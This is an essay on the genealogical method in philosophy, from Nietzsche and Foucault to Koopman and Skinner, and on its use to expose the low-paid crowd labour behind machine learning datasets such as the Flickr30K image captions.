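# The genealogical method in the study of technology, and its use to expose hidden labour in machine learning

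## What a genealogy of a technology sets out to do

In philosophy, a genealogy is a history of how a practice, concept or artefact took shape through accidents, conflicts and power relations, written to question its current standing. The method descends from Friedrich Nietzsche and Michel Foucault. Since 2020, researchers have applied it to the datasets used to train and test machine learning systems, especially the image collection ImageNet, and to the paid work of labelling the examples in them.

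### One photograph and its captions

Flickr30K is a widely used collection of captioned photographs. Image 8063007 shows a blond woman and a bald man with his arms crossed. Five people each wrote a caption for it. One wrote only that two people were standing inside, looking at each other. Another wrote "A worker is being scolded by her boss in a stern lecture." The other three also described a workplace, and one of them had a boss criticising a "hot, blond girl". *Stereotyping and Bias in the Flickr30K Dataset* (van Miltenburg, 2016) points out that four of the five captions contain information that cannot have come from the picture alone.

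Who decided that she was in trouble with her boss, what were they told to write, and how much were they paid? Partial answers exist, but finding them takes some research.

*From image descriptions to visual denotations* (Young, Lai and colleagues, 2014) introduced Flickr30K, a set of 31,783 photographs with 158,915 captions "obtained via crowdsourcing". Flickr30K incorporated an earlier set of about 8,000 photographs and reused its guidelines, which are in an online appendix to *Framing Image Description as a Ranking Task* (Hodosh, Young and Hockenmaier, 2013). Each description had to be a single sentence of under 100 characters, and the writers saw graded examples. "The dog is angry because he is hungry" was graded "Bad" because it is speculation. The sentence about the scolding broke that rule but stayed in the dataset. Hodosh and colleagues nonetheless wrote that their procedure had produced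 descriptions limited to what a viewer can get from the image. Van Miltenburg calls this an untested assumption, which seems fair, because it rested on an instruction that writers might not follow.

A third paper, *Collecting Image Annotations Using Amazon's Mechanical Turk* (Rashtchian, Young and colleagues, 2010), gives the pay. Workers were paid ten cents for describing five images, which took a little over three minutes on average, so they earned just under $2 an hour. Collecting five captions for each of the 8,000 photographs cost $812 plus Amazon's 10% fee. If image 8063007 was in that batch, its five captions cost ten cents altogether. If it was among the roughly 23,700 photographs that came later, we don't know what its captions cost, because Young and colleagues give no price.

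The hardest part is establishing who wrote the sentences, since even the researchers who bought them could not have said. Rashtchian and colleagues restricted the work to residents of the United States who had passed a forty-question test of spelling, grammar and judgement about descriptions. They could not check where these people lived, but assumed that most did live in the United States. By the time they published, 1,504 people had taken the test and about two thirds had passed. An intermediary company, Dolores Labs, administered the tasks and the payments.

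Someone who uses Flickr30K in November 2026 comes across none of this. *When AUC Meets Generative Reconstruction* (2026) describes each image as having "multiple human-written captions", and *Model Distribution-Aware Multimodal Dataset Distillation* (2026) mentions "five human-annotated captions per image". The web page where Young and colleagues offer the collection mentions "crowd-sourced captions" and gives no other information about the writers. Nobody hid the information, but each paper pointed to an earlier one, so a reader has to follow three citations, to the proceedings of a 2010 workshop, to find the ten cents. In *Data and its (dis)contents*, a survey of how the field handles data, Paullada, Raji and colleagues (2020) observe that the field's habits "tend to abstract away the human labor" in making datasets, and Flickr30K is a mild and ordinary example.

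### Datasets, labels and benchmarks

A machine learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples, whereas older software followed rules written by a programmer. A dataset is a collection of examples, often with labels. A label is the answer that goes with an example, such as a caption, a score or a category like "dog". Engineers train a model by adjusting it until its outputs come close to the labels, and they hold back some of the data to test it afterwards. The usual split for the Flickr30K dataset is 29,000 images for training, 1,000 for checking and tuning during training, and 1,000 for the final test.

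A dataset and a scoring rule become a benchmark when a whole field adopts them to compare models. On Flickr30K, the model receives a photograph and ranks a large pool of captions by how well they fit it. The usual score, Recall@K, is the share of photographs for which at least one of the original captions ranks in the top K, with K set at 1, 5 or 10. The test also runs in the other direction, from a caption to a pool of photographs. The survey *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) calls the captions that a model is supposed to find "ground-truth captions". Ground truth means the labels that the scorer treats as correct.

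The term sounds more solid than what it describes, because a guess that somebody typed in well under a minute can become the right answer and remain so for a decade. Suppose that image 8063007 is in the test portion. A model that ranks the caption about the stern lecture first gets full marks. A model that fills its top places with captions from other photographs, such as one about two people talking indoors, fails the item even if every word of that caption is true of the picture. Hodosh and colleagues noticed this problem in their own dataset when they asked people to judge which captions fitted which images, and found that their systems performed better than the scores based on the original captions had suggested.

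Annotation is the human work of labelling, rating, correcting or writing examples for a model. Some writers also use the word for automatic tagging. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), for example, the annotators of one huge web-scraped dataset are its curators, who ran a face detection program over it. *Reimagining Data Work* (2026) divides annotation into formulating a task, drawing up a labelling scheme and applying the scheme to the data. Small groups of researchers and practitioners usually do the first two, while large numbers of workers, often on low pay or none, do the third. Annotation is not limited to pictures. It also includes people's judgements of a chatbot's answers, which developers rely on to steer the model in a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

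The people who do this work are called annotators, labellers, raters and crowdworkers, among other names. "Data worker" is the broadest useful term, covering anyone a client pays to collect, annotate or check data, or to check a model's output.

### Platforms and outsourcing firms

A buyer of annotation usually goes to a crowdwork platform or to an outsourcing firm.

A crowdwork platform is a website that splits work into small tasks and pays for each one completed. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, which was used for the Flickr captions, a requester posts tasks, anonymous users do them, and the requester approves or rejects the results. Many requesters accept only workers with a high approval rate; Rashtchian and colleagues required at least 95% in their first trial. *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing* (2021) estimates that workers spend about 2.25 months of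 full-time effort on badly paid tasks before they qualify for better ones. It also repeats a 2018 finding that the median Mechanical Turk worker made $2.54 an hour, compared with a US federal minimum wage of $7.25. These figures are old and cover a single platform, and pay elsewhere may be quite different now.

An outsourcing firm employs data workers itself and sells their labour to technology companies. Smart, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Discipline and Label*, compare this to what manufacturers did with factories: the work moves to places with cheap labour, lower taxes and lighter regulation. Platform work is more scattered geographically, and by their account it offers few permanent jobs, few benefits and little chance to form a union. (Most of these researchers worked at Google, a company that depends on annotation, so they were writing about their own industry's supply chain.)

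In practice the two arrangements mix. Dolores Labs, for example, was an intermediary between the Illinois researchers and the platform. Both arrangements separate the person who uses a label from the person who made it, because the customer deals with either anonymous accounts on a platform or an outsourcing firm.

Documentation can close some of that distance without much difficulty. *FACET* (2023), a benchmark for detecting bias in vision systems, was published with the instructions its annotators received and the language requirements they had to meet. Large AI companies mostly disclose less. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores developers on a hundred questions, including one about how the people who produce new training data are paid, where they are and what protections they have. The average total was low, at 40 out of 100, and training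 data was among the most opaque topics. The 2024 average was 58, but the two figures are not directly comparable because Wan and colleagues rewrote many of the questions and scored some new companies. The total also covers far more than labour.

### Origins, development and social position

Smart and colleagues summarise the genealogical method by arguing that one can truly understand a phenomenon only by understanding its origins, its development and its overall place in larger social structures and forces. They take this idea from the philosopher Sally Haslanger.

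Asking about a dataset's origins means asking who built it, for what purpose and from what material, and who labelled it on what terms. For Flickr30K, the answers show why researchers had to pay for captions, which a reader could not learn from the captions alone. People who post photographs online rarely describe what is plainly in view. When Hodosh and colleagues checked 100 captions that other researchers had gathered from Flickr users, 67 described things that were not in the image, such as names and locations. A captioning system needs descriptions of what is visible, so the researchers bought them.

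Development covers how the dataset changed and how it gained its authority. The captioning began in 2009 with 1,000 images from a computer vision competition, then grew to 8,000 photographs from Flickr and later to nearly 32,000. Young and colleagues built the large version mainly to study inference between sentences, but it became a standard among researchers working on image description, whom the paper's conclusion had mentioned as other possible users.

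The question of social position is wider, and much harder to answer from documents. It covers who has the power to decide what the labels mean, who does the work and under what conditions, and whose lives the finished systems affect. For Flickr30K, that would include a labour market where plenty of people accept two cents a sentence, and a field where researchers treat a higher Recall@K as progress.

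The formula is too strong if taken literally, since an engineer can understand how to train a model on Flickr30K without knowing anything about 2009. A weaker version is easier to defend, which is that nobody can settle certain questions about a dataset, including whether its labels should count as ground truth, by looking at its contents alone. A genealogy differs from other thorough histories in its purpose, which the formula by itself does not capture. Smart and colleagues want to bring out the accidents and economic processes beneath a practice that its users treat as routine, and they say outright that they are not seeking a single, unified history of annotation.

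### Two aims, and how they come apart

A genealogy of a technology has two aims, both set out in *Bringing the People Back In* (Denton, Hanna and colleagues, 2020), the paper that proposed the method for machine learning data. The first aim is to "de-naturalize" datasets. A made thing is naturalised when it comes to seem given and people forget that it was made. Reversing this means showing that somebody made choices and could have made others. The second aim is to bring back the people, both the researchers who design datasets and the workers who fill them. The distinction matters because a study could name every professor involved and still leave the annotators anonymous.

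A study can achieve one of these aims without the other. Van Miltenburg's paper is not a genealogy, but it effectively unsettles the view that captions are plain records of what is in the pictures. Besides the scolding boss, it reports how often captions mentioned a baby's race. They mentioned that a baby was white in under 1% of the 504 pictures with white babies, but mentioned race much more often when the baby was black (four of 36) or Asian (three of 66), as if white were the default. These numbers are tiny, so the pattern is a hint at best. However, the paper still calls the people who wrote the captions "annotators" and "the crowd" throughout, and never mentions their pay or working conditions.

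Rashtchian and colleagues, by contrast, report the wage, the minutes worked, the entrance test and the middleman. That is more than most dataset papers report, but they question none of it. They treat the workers as a source of spelling mistakes and conclude that a screening test gets better sentences for less money.

Denton and colleagues write of making data infrastructure visible and "thus" de-naturalising it, which implies that the first leads to the second. Flickr30K is a difficult case for that inference. By the time they wrote, its labour arrangements had been in print for ten years, and anyone could find them by following three citations, yet it remained a standard benchmark. Perhaps nobody looked, or perhaps people looked and saw nothing strange in paying two cents a sentence.

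## Genealogy in Nietzsche, Foucault and later philosophers

### Nietzsche on punishment

Genealogy needs an argument for why a history might cast doubt on its subject, because learning that somebody paid two cents for a caption does not by itself make anyone doubt the caption. Friedrich Nietzsche was the first of the philosophers who developed genealogy to make this argument, using the example of punishment.

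In *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887), three essays on the origins of moral ideas, Nietzsche argues that the purposes people now give for punishment, such as deterrence or revenge, do not show why it began. His main target is Paul Rée, a former friend who explained morality as a set of habits useful to the species. Rée believed that punishment was meant from the start to terrify people. Nietzsche replies in the preface that terror was neither essential to punishment nor part of it at first, and that people added it later, in particular circumstances.

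The full argument is in sections 12 and 13 of the book's *Second Essay*. Nietzsche complains that earlier writers confused the origin of punishment with its purpose. They picked a purpose it serves now and "set this end at the beginning", as the cause. He compares this to the old belief that the eye was made to see and the hand to grasp. He argues instead that whoever gains power over an existing custom or institution puts it to a new use, which obscures or erases its old meaning. On this view, the history of a custom is a chain of reinterpretations whose causes may be unrelated to one another.

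Nietzsche separates the procedure of punishment, the fixed sequence of things done to the offender, from the meaning people attach to it, which keeps changing while the procedure lasts. He lists eleven such meanings, including preventing further harm, compensating victims, frightening onlookers and supplying slaves for the mines. Punishment has also been a festival at which the victors humiliated a beaten enemy, and a fee the offender paid to the authority protecting him from his victims' revenge. In modern Europe these meanings have fused, so nobody can say exactly what punishment is for. Nietzsche concludes that "it is only that which has no history, which can be defined".

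Nietzsche applies this argument in section 14. If punishment has had so many purposes, none of them is beyond question, and he rejects the one that he thinks most people regard as essential, which is to awaken a sense of guilt. He says that punishment mostly hardens people. The convict has watched the authorities spy, trick, bribe and set traps with a clear conscience, and has trouble seeing why the same acts were wicked when he did them.

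Nietzsche's account is thin as history. He admits that his list rests on "comparatively small and accidental material", and he infers that the procedure is older than its use as punishment from his own general principle, without documentary evidence. The principle is also too sweeping, since some things, such as door locks, still do what their inventors meant them to do. But it supports a good rule of caution, that the present use of a practice is poor evidence of how it began. A small example is Flickr30K, which became a benchmark for a task that was not its makers' main concern. The rule does not depend on Nietzsche's further claim that every change of use expresses a "Will to Power".

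### Foucault's case against origins

The French philosopher Michel Foucault developed these remarks into a method around 1970. Until then he had called his work archaeology, meaning the description of the rules that fix what people in a period can say and know. His essay on genealogy appeared in French in 1971. In the English version, *Nietzsche, Genealogy, History*, Foucault (1977) describes genealogy as "gray, meticulous, and patiently documentary" and opposes it to the search for "origins". Genealogists do study beginnings, but the origin he objects to seeking is a pure and authoritative one, for which he uses the German word *Ursprung*. He gives three reasons for not looking for it.

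One reason is that the search for an *Ursprung* assumes that a thing has an essence, a pure form that existed before any accidents happened to it. Foucault says that a historian who looks will find either no essence or one that people put together piecemeal from unrelated materials. For example, he follows Nietzsche in tracing scholars' devotion to truth to their hatred of each other and their endless arguments. By the same reasoning, no original act of pure punishing underlies the eleven uses of punishment.

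He also objects to the belief that things were at their finest when they were new, since real beginnings are often low and faintly ridiculous. Foucault quotes Nietzsche's joke that the path back to man's divine birth is now closed because a monkey stands at the entrance. A genealogist studying punishment, for example, should not expect to find that it began with a wise judge.

Foucault rejects the idea that the truth about a thing was plain at its origin and that later talk has obscured it. If he is right, the oldest legal code cannot settle what punishment really is. He goes much further and calls truth itself a kind of error that has hardened over history until nobody can refute it. That seems a mistake, because he also tells genealogists to work from documents, and they need some of those documents to be accurate. The narrower point, that the earliest account of a practice has no special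 authority, is enough for the method.

### Descent and emergence

Foucault replaces *Ursprung* with two other German words that translators also tend to render as "origin".

For Foucault, *Herkunft*, or descent, is the mixed ancestry of a thing. A genealogist studies it by following many lines backwards and recording the "accidents, the minute deviations", the reversals and the miscalculations along each. A family tree drawn to prove a claim to a title follows only one line. Foucault includes the others because they break up the apparent unity of whatever descended from them. He adds that descent shows in the body, for example in people's digestion and nerves, so a genealogist has to study how people lived as well as what they thought.

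Four years after the essay, Foucault applied this approach to punishment in *Discipline and Punish* (1975). He argues that the general use of imprisonment did not originate with the reformers who rewrote Europe's penal codes in the late eighteenth century. "This prison came from elsewhere", he writes. In the chapter on training, its ancestors include a French military school that graded pupils by conduct and marked the grades with coloured epaulettes, and hospitals where doctors' visits became regular and record-keeping expanded. Another is the schools of a Catholic teaching order, which counted both privileges and extra work in points, so that a pupil who owed six points could hand in a privilege worth ten and get four back. None of these institutions existed to deal with crime, but the habit of watching people closely and grading them entered the prison from places like these.

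*Entstehung*, or emergence, is the struggle in which a thing appears, which Foucault calls the "entry of forces". The opponents are unequal, and nobody can take credit for the result, because it comes from their clash, not from anyone's plan. His example is punishment, which has served at different times to avenge, to exclude an aggressor, to compensate a victim and to create fear. He treats each use as an episode in which one party took control of the practice. Rules are "empty in themselves", he says, so success goes to those who can seize them and turn them against the people who made them.

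*Discipline and Punish* describes the struggle in which imprisonment emerged. Around 1800 French peasants were resisting conscription and new property laws, while workers broke machines and formed illegal associations. Officials and philanthropists came to fear the lower classes as a criminal mass. In that setting, public punishment had become risky. In July 1836 over 100,000 people watched a gang of chained convicts leave Paris. Convicts threw their wooden bowls at the police, spectators fought, and looters robbed houses along the route. The following year the authorities replaced the chain gang with plain black carriages divided into cells. There had been violent criticism of such displays for years, and humane feeling may have contributed to the change, but Foucault's account suggests that crowd control was at least as important a motive.

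### Power that forms kinds of person

Foucault's *Discipline and Punish* opens with the execution of Robert-François Damiens in Paris in 1757 for attacking the king. The executioners tore his flesh with pincers and tried to pull him apart with four horses, then with six. When that failed, they used knives. Foucault then quotes, with little comment, a timetable for young prisoners in Paris from about eighty years later. They get up at a drum-roll, work for nine hours a day and spend two hours on lessons.

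Foucault accepts that punishment became less bloody, but he thinks the usual explanation, that people became more humane, stops historians from looking further. His first rule for the study is to ask what punishment brings about as well as what it represses.

Foucault argues that the prison also produced the delinquent. A court convicts an offender for a particular act, but a prison that means to reform him needs to know much more about him, including his upbringing, temperament and habits. French prisons therefore had to keep a standard report on each inmate, with observations by the governor, the chaplain and the instructor. Experts then sorted the inmates into types. A doctor named Ferrus proposed three, each with its own regime. He thought intelligent but perverted convicts should live alone and wear masks of metal netting when they had to meet others. Weak and passive ones should sleep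 alone but work together, and could talk if they did so aloud. Those he considered incapable should live in small groups under strict surveillance. In this way the criminal became a type of person who existed before his crime and whom a science, criminology, could study.

The courts changed too. Under article 64 of the French penal code of 1810, an act was not a crime if the accused was insane when he committed it. Nineteenth-century judges nevertheless began to treat people as both guilty and somewhat mad. After a ruling in 1958, psychiatrists had to answer questions about what sort of man the convicted person was: whether he was dangerous, whether he was susceptible to punishment, and whether he was curable.

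When Foucault writes that "power produces; it produces reality", he means that the files, the experts and the regimes created a category of person, not that prisons invented theft. The people whom officials placed in that category then had to live as members of it. Written records matter a great deal in this account. For centuries, only the powerful had their lives written down. From the eighteenth century, schools, armies and hospitals kept notes on ordinary people, and each pupil or patient became a "case" to compare with others and correct. Foucault even says that the modern "soul", the inner self that psychologists examine, is real and that practices of supervision produce it.

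Foucault is most convincing about records, because he can point to the forms and to the people who filled them in. He is less convincing about why the prison has lasted. Critics had complained for a century and a half that it turned first offenders into habitual ones. Foucault suggests that this apparent failure was useful because it gave the police a small, enclosed group of criminals whom they could watch and sometimes use, in place of widespread lawbreaking that might become political. It may have done so, but an arrangement can suit the authorities without surviving for that reason, and Foucault concedes that nobody had calculated how much lawbreaking grew around 1800. Nietzsche's warning against inferring a thing's cause from its use applies here too, though he was writing about how things begin and Foucault is explaining how the prison survived.

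### Vindicatory, subversive and problematising genealogies

A genealogy can make its subject look better, worse or merely less inevitable. According to NDPR's review of his *Genealogy as Critique* (2013), the American philosopher Colin Koopman divides genealogies along these lines, contrasting Foucault's "problematizing" method with Nietzsche's subversive genealogy and the vindicatory genealogy of the English philosopher Bernard Williams.

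A vindicatory genealogy gives its readers more reason to value something. In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), Williams imagines a simple society whose members rely on each other for information, since nobody can be everywhere. They need informants who take care to get things right and who say what they believe. Williams argues that these habits are reliable only if people value them for their own sake, because someone who tells the truth only when it benefits them is not much use as an informant. A reader can accept this account of where the value of truthfulness comes from and still hold that value. Williams's story is largely and deliberately fictional, whereas Foucault's genealogies draw on historical documents.

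Nietzsche's genealogy is subversive because he wants to bring down Christian morality, which he traces to the resentment of the weak against the strong. But he did not think a shabby origin was enough to discredit it. Sluga, in *I am simply a Nietzschean*, an essay on Foucault's debt to Nietzsche, points out that Nietzsche explicitly allowed that a morality could grow out of an error without losing its value. On Sluga's reading, Nietzsche therefore needed a complete history of the whole system of values, including the value of truth, so that no surviving value could support the rest. He hoped that many scholars would work on it together.

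Foucault worked on a smaller scale, writing about particular institutions in particular centuries. His genealogies remove the impression that things had to turn out as they did, and Sluga concludes that they neither destroy nor vindicate their subjects. In Koopman's terms, a problematising genealogy turns something that people took for granted into a problem they can work on. It implies no verdict, so a reader could finish *Discipline and Punish* and still decide that prisons are the best option available.

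Saar, in *Genealogy and Subjectivity* (2002), disputes that the method is so neutral. He agrees that showing how a thing could have been otherwise does not devalue it. But he argues that genealogists also describe the past in terms of power, subjection and struggle, and that readers who have absorbed this description have already begun to judge. He notes that the first readers of *Discipline and Punish* immediately took it as a fundamental attack on existing institutions. Saar seems right about the book's effect, but Koopman's division is still useful because a genealogist who uses it must say which of the three results the evidence supports. A historian who shows only that a dataset could have been different has made it a problem but has not yet shown that it is bad.

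### From prisons to data

Saar also thinks that genealogy works only on things whose meaning changes once their history is known, and that it belongs where people's identities and self-understanding take shape. Morality and madness easily meet these conditions. A technical standard or a collection of photographs has no self-understanding, so a genealogist of technology has to show that it helps to shape how people understand themselves.

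Koopman tries to show this for data in *How We Became Our Data* (2019). His publisher, the University of Chicago Press, lists three American case studies: identity documents (1913–1937), the measurement of psychological traits (1917–1937), and the role of race in credit (1923–1937).

The birth certificate is the clearest case. According to the Anthropology Book Forum, the issuing of certificates began in the United States with a Pennsylvania bill in 1905, which other states copied. The Census Bureau pushed for better records by auditing the states, but coverage became universal only in the mid-1930s, when the government introduced Social Security numbers. People now needed proof of age to work and to receive benefits, and the state could track their wages. A document that census officials had promoted became a condition of earning a living, which is the sort of change of use that Nietzsche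 described. Koopman concludes that the Social Security number helped to fix "a stable kind of person".

The other two cases follow the same pattern with different records. Psychologists turned personality into something "measurable and differentiable", and lenders came to rely on records that had race built into them. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* to the book quotes Koopman's summary of the change, that "information began to precede the person". When a child was born in 1940, a form already existed with blanks for sex, race and the parents' names and occupations.

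Koopman calls this power infopower and locates it in formatting, the design of the blanks, categories and scales that determine in advance what a record can contain. The blog inkdroid (2019), which discusses his argument, connects the term to Foucault's "biopower", the control of populations, and stresses that formats do more than carry messages. A clerk who fills in a form passes on information, but the form's designer has already decided which facts about a person will count. Unlike surveillance, this does not require the designer to watch anybody, and the designer may have wanted only tidy statistics.

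In a summary reproduced in Progressive Geographies' *Colin Koopman, How We Became Our Data* (2020), the philosopher Ladelle McWhorter lists three claims that Koopman's book makes. The first is that a new sort of subject, the "informational person", emerged over the past century. The second is that it formed within record-keeping practices that at first had little to do with each other. The third is that this subject "is us". The second claim concerns descent in Foucault's sense, and the three case studies suit it well, since registrars, psychologists and lenders had separate reasons for keeping records.

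The claim that people have become their data is harder to establish. The birth certificate shows that officials and employers came to deal with people through their records, and that a person without papers could lose a job or a pension. Registration forms are poor evidence that this also changed how people understood themselves, because nobody used them to write down how it felt to be registered. The weaker conclusion, that records had real power over people's lives, at least partly meets Saar's condition, because a format that determines who can work also partly determines what people can be.

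Bacchi (2022), in *a genealogy of data*, links Koopman's argument to two ideas from her earlier writing, that data is produced and that data is productive. The story of Flickr30K's captions was about how data is produced. Genealogists who follow Koopman also have to ask what a dataset produces, including the categories into which it sorts the people it describes and the roles it gives to the people who fill it in.

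### Did Foucault misread Nietzsche?

Several scholars think that the method's philosophical pedigree is faulty. Stevens (2003) makes the most combative case in *On the Morals of Genealogy*, arguing that Nietzsche used "genealogy" as an insult. In 1873 he had mocked the theologian David Strauss by associating him with "ape-genealogists", and in the *Genealogy* (1887) the genealogists are Rée and other followers of Darwin, whom Nietzsche dismisses as naive and even worthless. He wanted history from them. On her account, the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze turned the insult into the name of a method in 1962, Foucault followed him, and a generation of academics followed Foucault. She points out that the word appears in none of the texts by Nietzsche that Foucault cites in his arguments about genealogy, except for passages in the *Genealogy* itself. She also objects that an ordinary genealogy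 traces a continuous line of ancestors, which Foucault says genealogy does not do.

Stevens's evidence is good, but not all of it supports the same conclusion. In a passage of the preface that she quotes, Nietzsche writes that grey is "a hundred times more vital for a genealogist of morals than blue". Grey stands for documents and blue for speculation. The passage reads more like advice to genealogists than a dismissal of them, and Stevens admits that one or two passages, taken alone, leave it unclear whether Nietzsche wanted to improve genealogy or replace it.

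Sluga also disputes Foucault's reading of Nietzsche's German terms. Foucault contrasts two words for origin, *Ursprung* and *Herkunft*, which suggests that Nietzsche kept them apart, but he concedes, partly in a footnote, that the *Genealogy* often uses them interchangeably. Sluga thinks that even this concession is wrong. He cites a sentence about the "long history" of the *Herkunft* of responsibility, and argues that *Ursprung* would not fit there because an origin cannot literally have a long history. He thinks Nietzsche did want to find the origin of morality, and that Foucault plays this down. Sluga also argues that Foucault misreads *wirkliche Historie* when he renders it as "effective history" and contrasts it with the work of traditional historians, because Nietzsche meant real history as opposed to Rée's speculation.

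Foucault probably bent Nietzsche to his own purposes, and he more or less said so. In his last interview, which Sluga quotes, he called himself "simply a Nietzschean" but said he had used Nietzsche's texts, along with some "anti-Nietzschean theses", to see what he could do in one field or another.

The genealogical method does not depend on Foucault's reading of Nietzsche. Nietzsche makes his argument about punishment in sections 12 and 13, whatever he called his method, and Stevens concedes that much of what he called history is what Foucault and his followers call genealogy. Historians can use archives to investigate whether the prison borrowed its routines from schools and barracks, and the meaning of Nietzsche's German terms is irrelevant to that question. The dispute does matter to writers who use Nietzsche's name to suggest that a genealogy discredits its subject. If Sluga is right,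 Nietzsche thought that discrediting a subject this way would require a history of the whole system of values, which is far more than a study of one prison or one dataset provides. Anyone who defends the method by its descent from Nietzsche is also claiming a noble origin for it, and Foucault gives three reasons in his essay for not doing that.

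## How genealogy differs from the history of ideas and from archaeology

Long before Foucault took up genealogy, historians of ideas were studying how ideas arise, change and pass between thinkers. Foucault defined his own work against theirs, at first under the name of archaeology. His objections apply much more strongly to the American philosopher Arthur Lovejoy than to the English historian Quentin Skinner.

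### Lovejoy's unit-ideas

In *The Great Chain of Being*, Lovejoy (1936) proposed breaking philosophers' systems into components, which he called "unit-ideas", much as a chemist breaks a compound into elements. He thought that the number of distinct philosophical ideas was limited, and that most systems were original in how they combined these ideas rather than in the ideas themselves.

Lovejoy's unit-ideas are more basic than God, Christianity or most things ending in "-ism". They are often assumptions that seemed so natural to the people who held them that they were never stated. God is not a unit-idea because Aristotle's God had almost nothing in common with the God of the Sermon on the Mount. An example of an unstated assumption comes from the many Enlightenment writers who admitted that the universe was vast and complicated but presumed that the truths people need are simple, and so tended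 to think that political problems were easy to solve. In *The Great Chain of Being*, Lovejoy mainly followed the old picture of the universe as a chain of beings from Greek philosophy to the Romantics, through theology, poetry and biology.

Lovejoy rightly warned that the comparison with chemistry "has its dangers". His best example of an element is the principle of plenitude, a component of the chain of being. It is roughly the idea that everything that can exist does exist. In 1976 the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka objected that this principle is itself a compound and has different consequences in different contexts. If so, it is hard to say which ideas would count as elements.

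### Skinner on what authors were doing

Skinner made a more radical objection in *Meaning and Understanding in the History of Ideas* (1969). He denied that an idea has a history of its own. He argued that there are only people who used it at particular times and for particular purposes, so a historian has to find out what an author was doing in writing a text, such as defending a position or mocking one. Skinner took this approach from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who had pointed out that people perform actions, such as warning and promising, by speaking.

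One of his examples is a Renaissance tract that advises a prince to learn how not to be virtuous. The advice is easy to understand, but the historian has to read other tracts to find out what the writer was doing by giving it. If many tracts gave the same advice, the writer was repeating a commonplace, and if almost nobody had given it in public before, the writer was attacking one.

### Foucault's objections, and how far they reach

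In the same year, Foucault (1969) attacked the history of ideas as a whole in *The Archaeology of Knowledge*, with mainly French scholars in mind. *A 'Mode of Work'*, a chapter on Foucault in *Ideas in Time*, describes a tradition whose members looked for the true originator of a thought and then arranged later thinkers in one series by how closely they resembled earlier ones. Foucault summed up the themes of this tradition as "Genesis, continuity, totalization", meaning the search for beginnings, the assumption of unbroken development and the gathering of many things into one whole.

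Foucault thought that finding out who said something first explains little. He argued that even if Diderot and Lamarck, or Benoît de Maillet and Darwin, formulated evolution in the same way, the later writer was not repeating the earlier one, because each formulation belonged to a different set of statements.

Foucault's complaint about continuity is partly about historians' motives. A history without breaks offers a "privileged shelter for the sovereignty of consciousness", because it lets people believe that the human mind has been in charge all along and will recover whatever it has lost. Foucault therefore wanted historians to begin by discarding notions such as "tradition", which assume the continuity they are supposed to demonstrate. This may be a fair account of why smooth histories are popular, but it does not show that any particular one is false.

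He also refused to treat the author as the source of a text's content. He looked for rules that run through many people's writings, whatever each writer intended.

The complaint about continuity applies to Lovejoy, since his units survive for two thousand years. The complaint about authorship applies to him less than one might expect, because he broke individual philosophers' systems into parts and thought that philosophers often didn't suspect what their own systems contained. The first two objections largely don't apply to Skinner. He disliked the hunt for precursors as much as Foucault did, and his point about the prince, that saying the same words can be a different act, is close to Foucault's point about Diderot and Lamarck. The third objection does apply to Skinner, since he still wanted to know what authors intended, although he looked for the answer in the public conventions of their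 time rather than in their private thoughts.

Skinner later wrote genealogies himself. In *A Genealogy of the Modern State* (2009) he argued that writers in English had never agreed on one concept of the "state", and he traced several rival concepts from around 1600 onwards. He still worked mostly from political texts and the disputes they belonged to, but he now aimed to unsettle a definition that present-day readers take for granted, in which "the state" means little more than the government. He also wanted to revive a displaced concept, that of the state as a person distinct from both rulers and ruled. A historian of ideas can evidently write a genealogy and still study authors and their intentions.

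### Archaeology in Foucault's sense

Foucault's archaeology looks for the rules that determine which statements people make. The grammar and vocabulary of a language allow endless sentences, but only some of them ever appear as serious statements about a subject such as plants or money. The naturalists Buffon and Linnaeus, for example, opposed each other, but they could disagree because they used the same set of concepts and were talking about "the same thing". Foucault thought that Darwin and Diderot were not talking about the same thing. He called the general system of such rules the "archive", a confusing name because he did not mean a collection of documents.

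An archaeologist in Foucault's sense describes how statements are related and does not look for hidden meanings in them. The word "archaeology" is therefore misleading. Foucault wrote that it has nothing to do with "geological excavation" and that beneath people's statements "there is no sub-text". In *Foucault's Archaeology*, a commentary on *The Archaeology of Knowledge*, Webb contrasts the method with the kind of reading associated with Marx, Nietzsche and Freud, who looked for a truth concealed behind what people say.

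Archaeology has trouble accounting for change. Webb notes that if each set of rules is irreducible to any other, history may turn into "a collection of frozen tableaux", although he thinks Foucault can reply that some regularities carry on across a break while others stop. Krarup (2021) argues in *Archaeological Methodology* that Foucault went on using archaeology all his life, sometimes under other labels, and that no insoluble dilemma forced him to abandon it for genealogy. The 1969 book gives this argument some support, since it already describes what people say as an asset and "the object of a struggle, a political struggle".

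The two methods can share a subject. For example, the doctor Ferrus divided French convicts into three types. An archaeologist would ask what rules made "a type of convict" something a doctor could claim to know about. A genealogist would ask how prisons came to need such types, and what happened to the men officials sorted into them.

### The approaches compared

| Approach | What the historian studies | What explains change | What counts as evidence | What the result is for |
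|---|---|---|---|---|
| History of ideas (Lovejoy) | Unit-ideas that recur in different systems | New combinations of old ideas, and conflicts between them | Texts from many fields and centuries | Making a mass of past doctrine easier to grasp |
| History of ideas (Skinner) | What authors were doing in writing | Authors who turn existing conventions to new purposes | A text and the others in the same dispute | Recovering what a text meant, and sometimes a lost way of thinking |
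| Archaeology (Foucault) | Rules that fix what people can say and know | Shifts in the rules, which the historian describes more than explains | Statements, whoever made them | Showing that present ways of thinking have limits |
| Genealogy | How a practice, concept or artefact took shape | Accidents, conflicts and power relations | Texts, plus records of what people did and had done to them | Questioning the thing's present standing |

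The differences in evidence probably matter most for a study of technology. Researchers paid ten cents for five captions of a photograph in Flickr30K. The payment was neither an idea nor an argument, so Lovejoy would have had no use for it, and Skinner might have used it only as background to a paper by those researchers. For a genealogist it is a central fact, because it helps to explain how the captions came to exist.

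### *Excavating AI*

In September 2019 the researcher Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen published *Excavating AI*, an essay that made archaeology a familiar word in discussions of machine learning data. They report spending two years studying hundreds of image collections, and they call the project "an archeology of datasets". They describe it as digging through layers to uncover the assumptions built into a dataset. The layers are the taxonomy (the whole scheme of categories), the class (an individual category) and the single labelled image.

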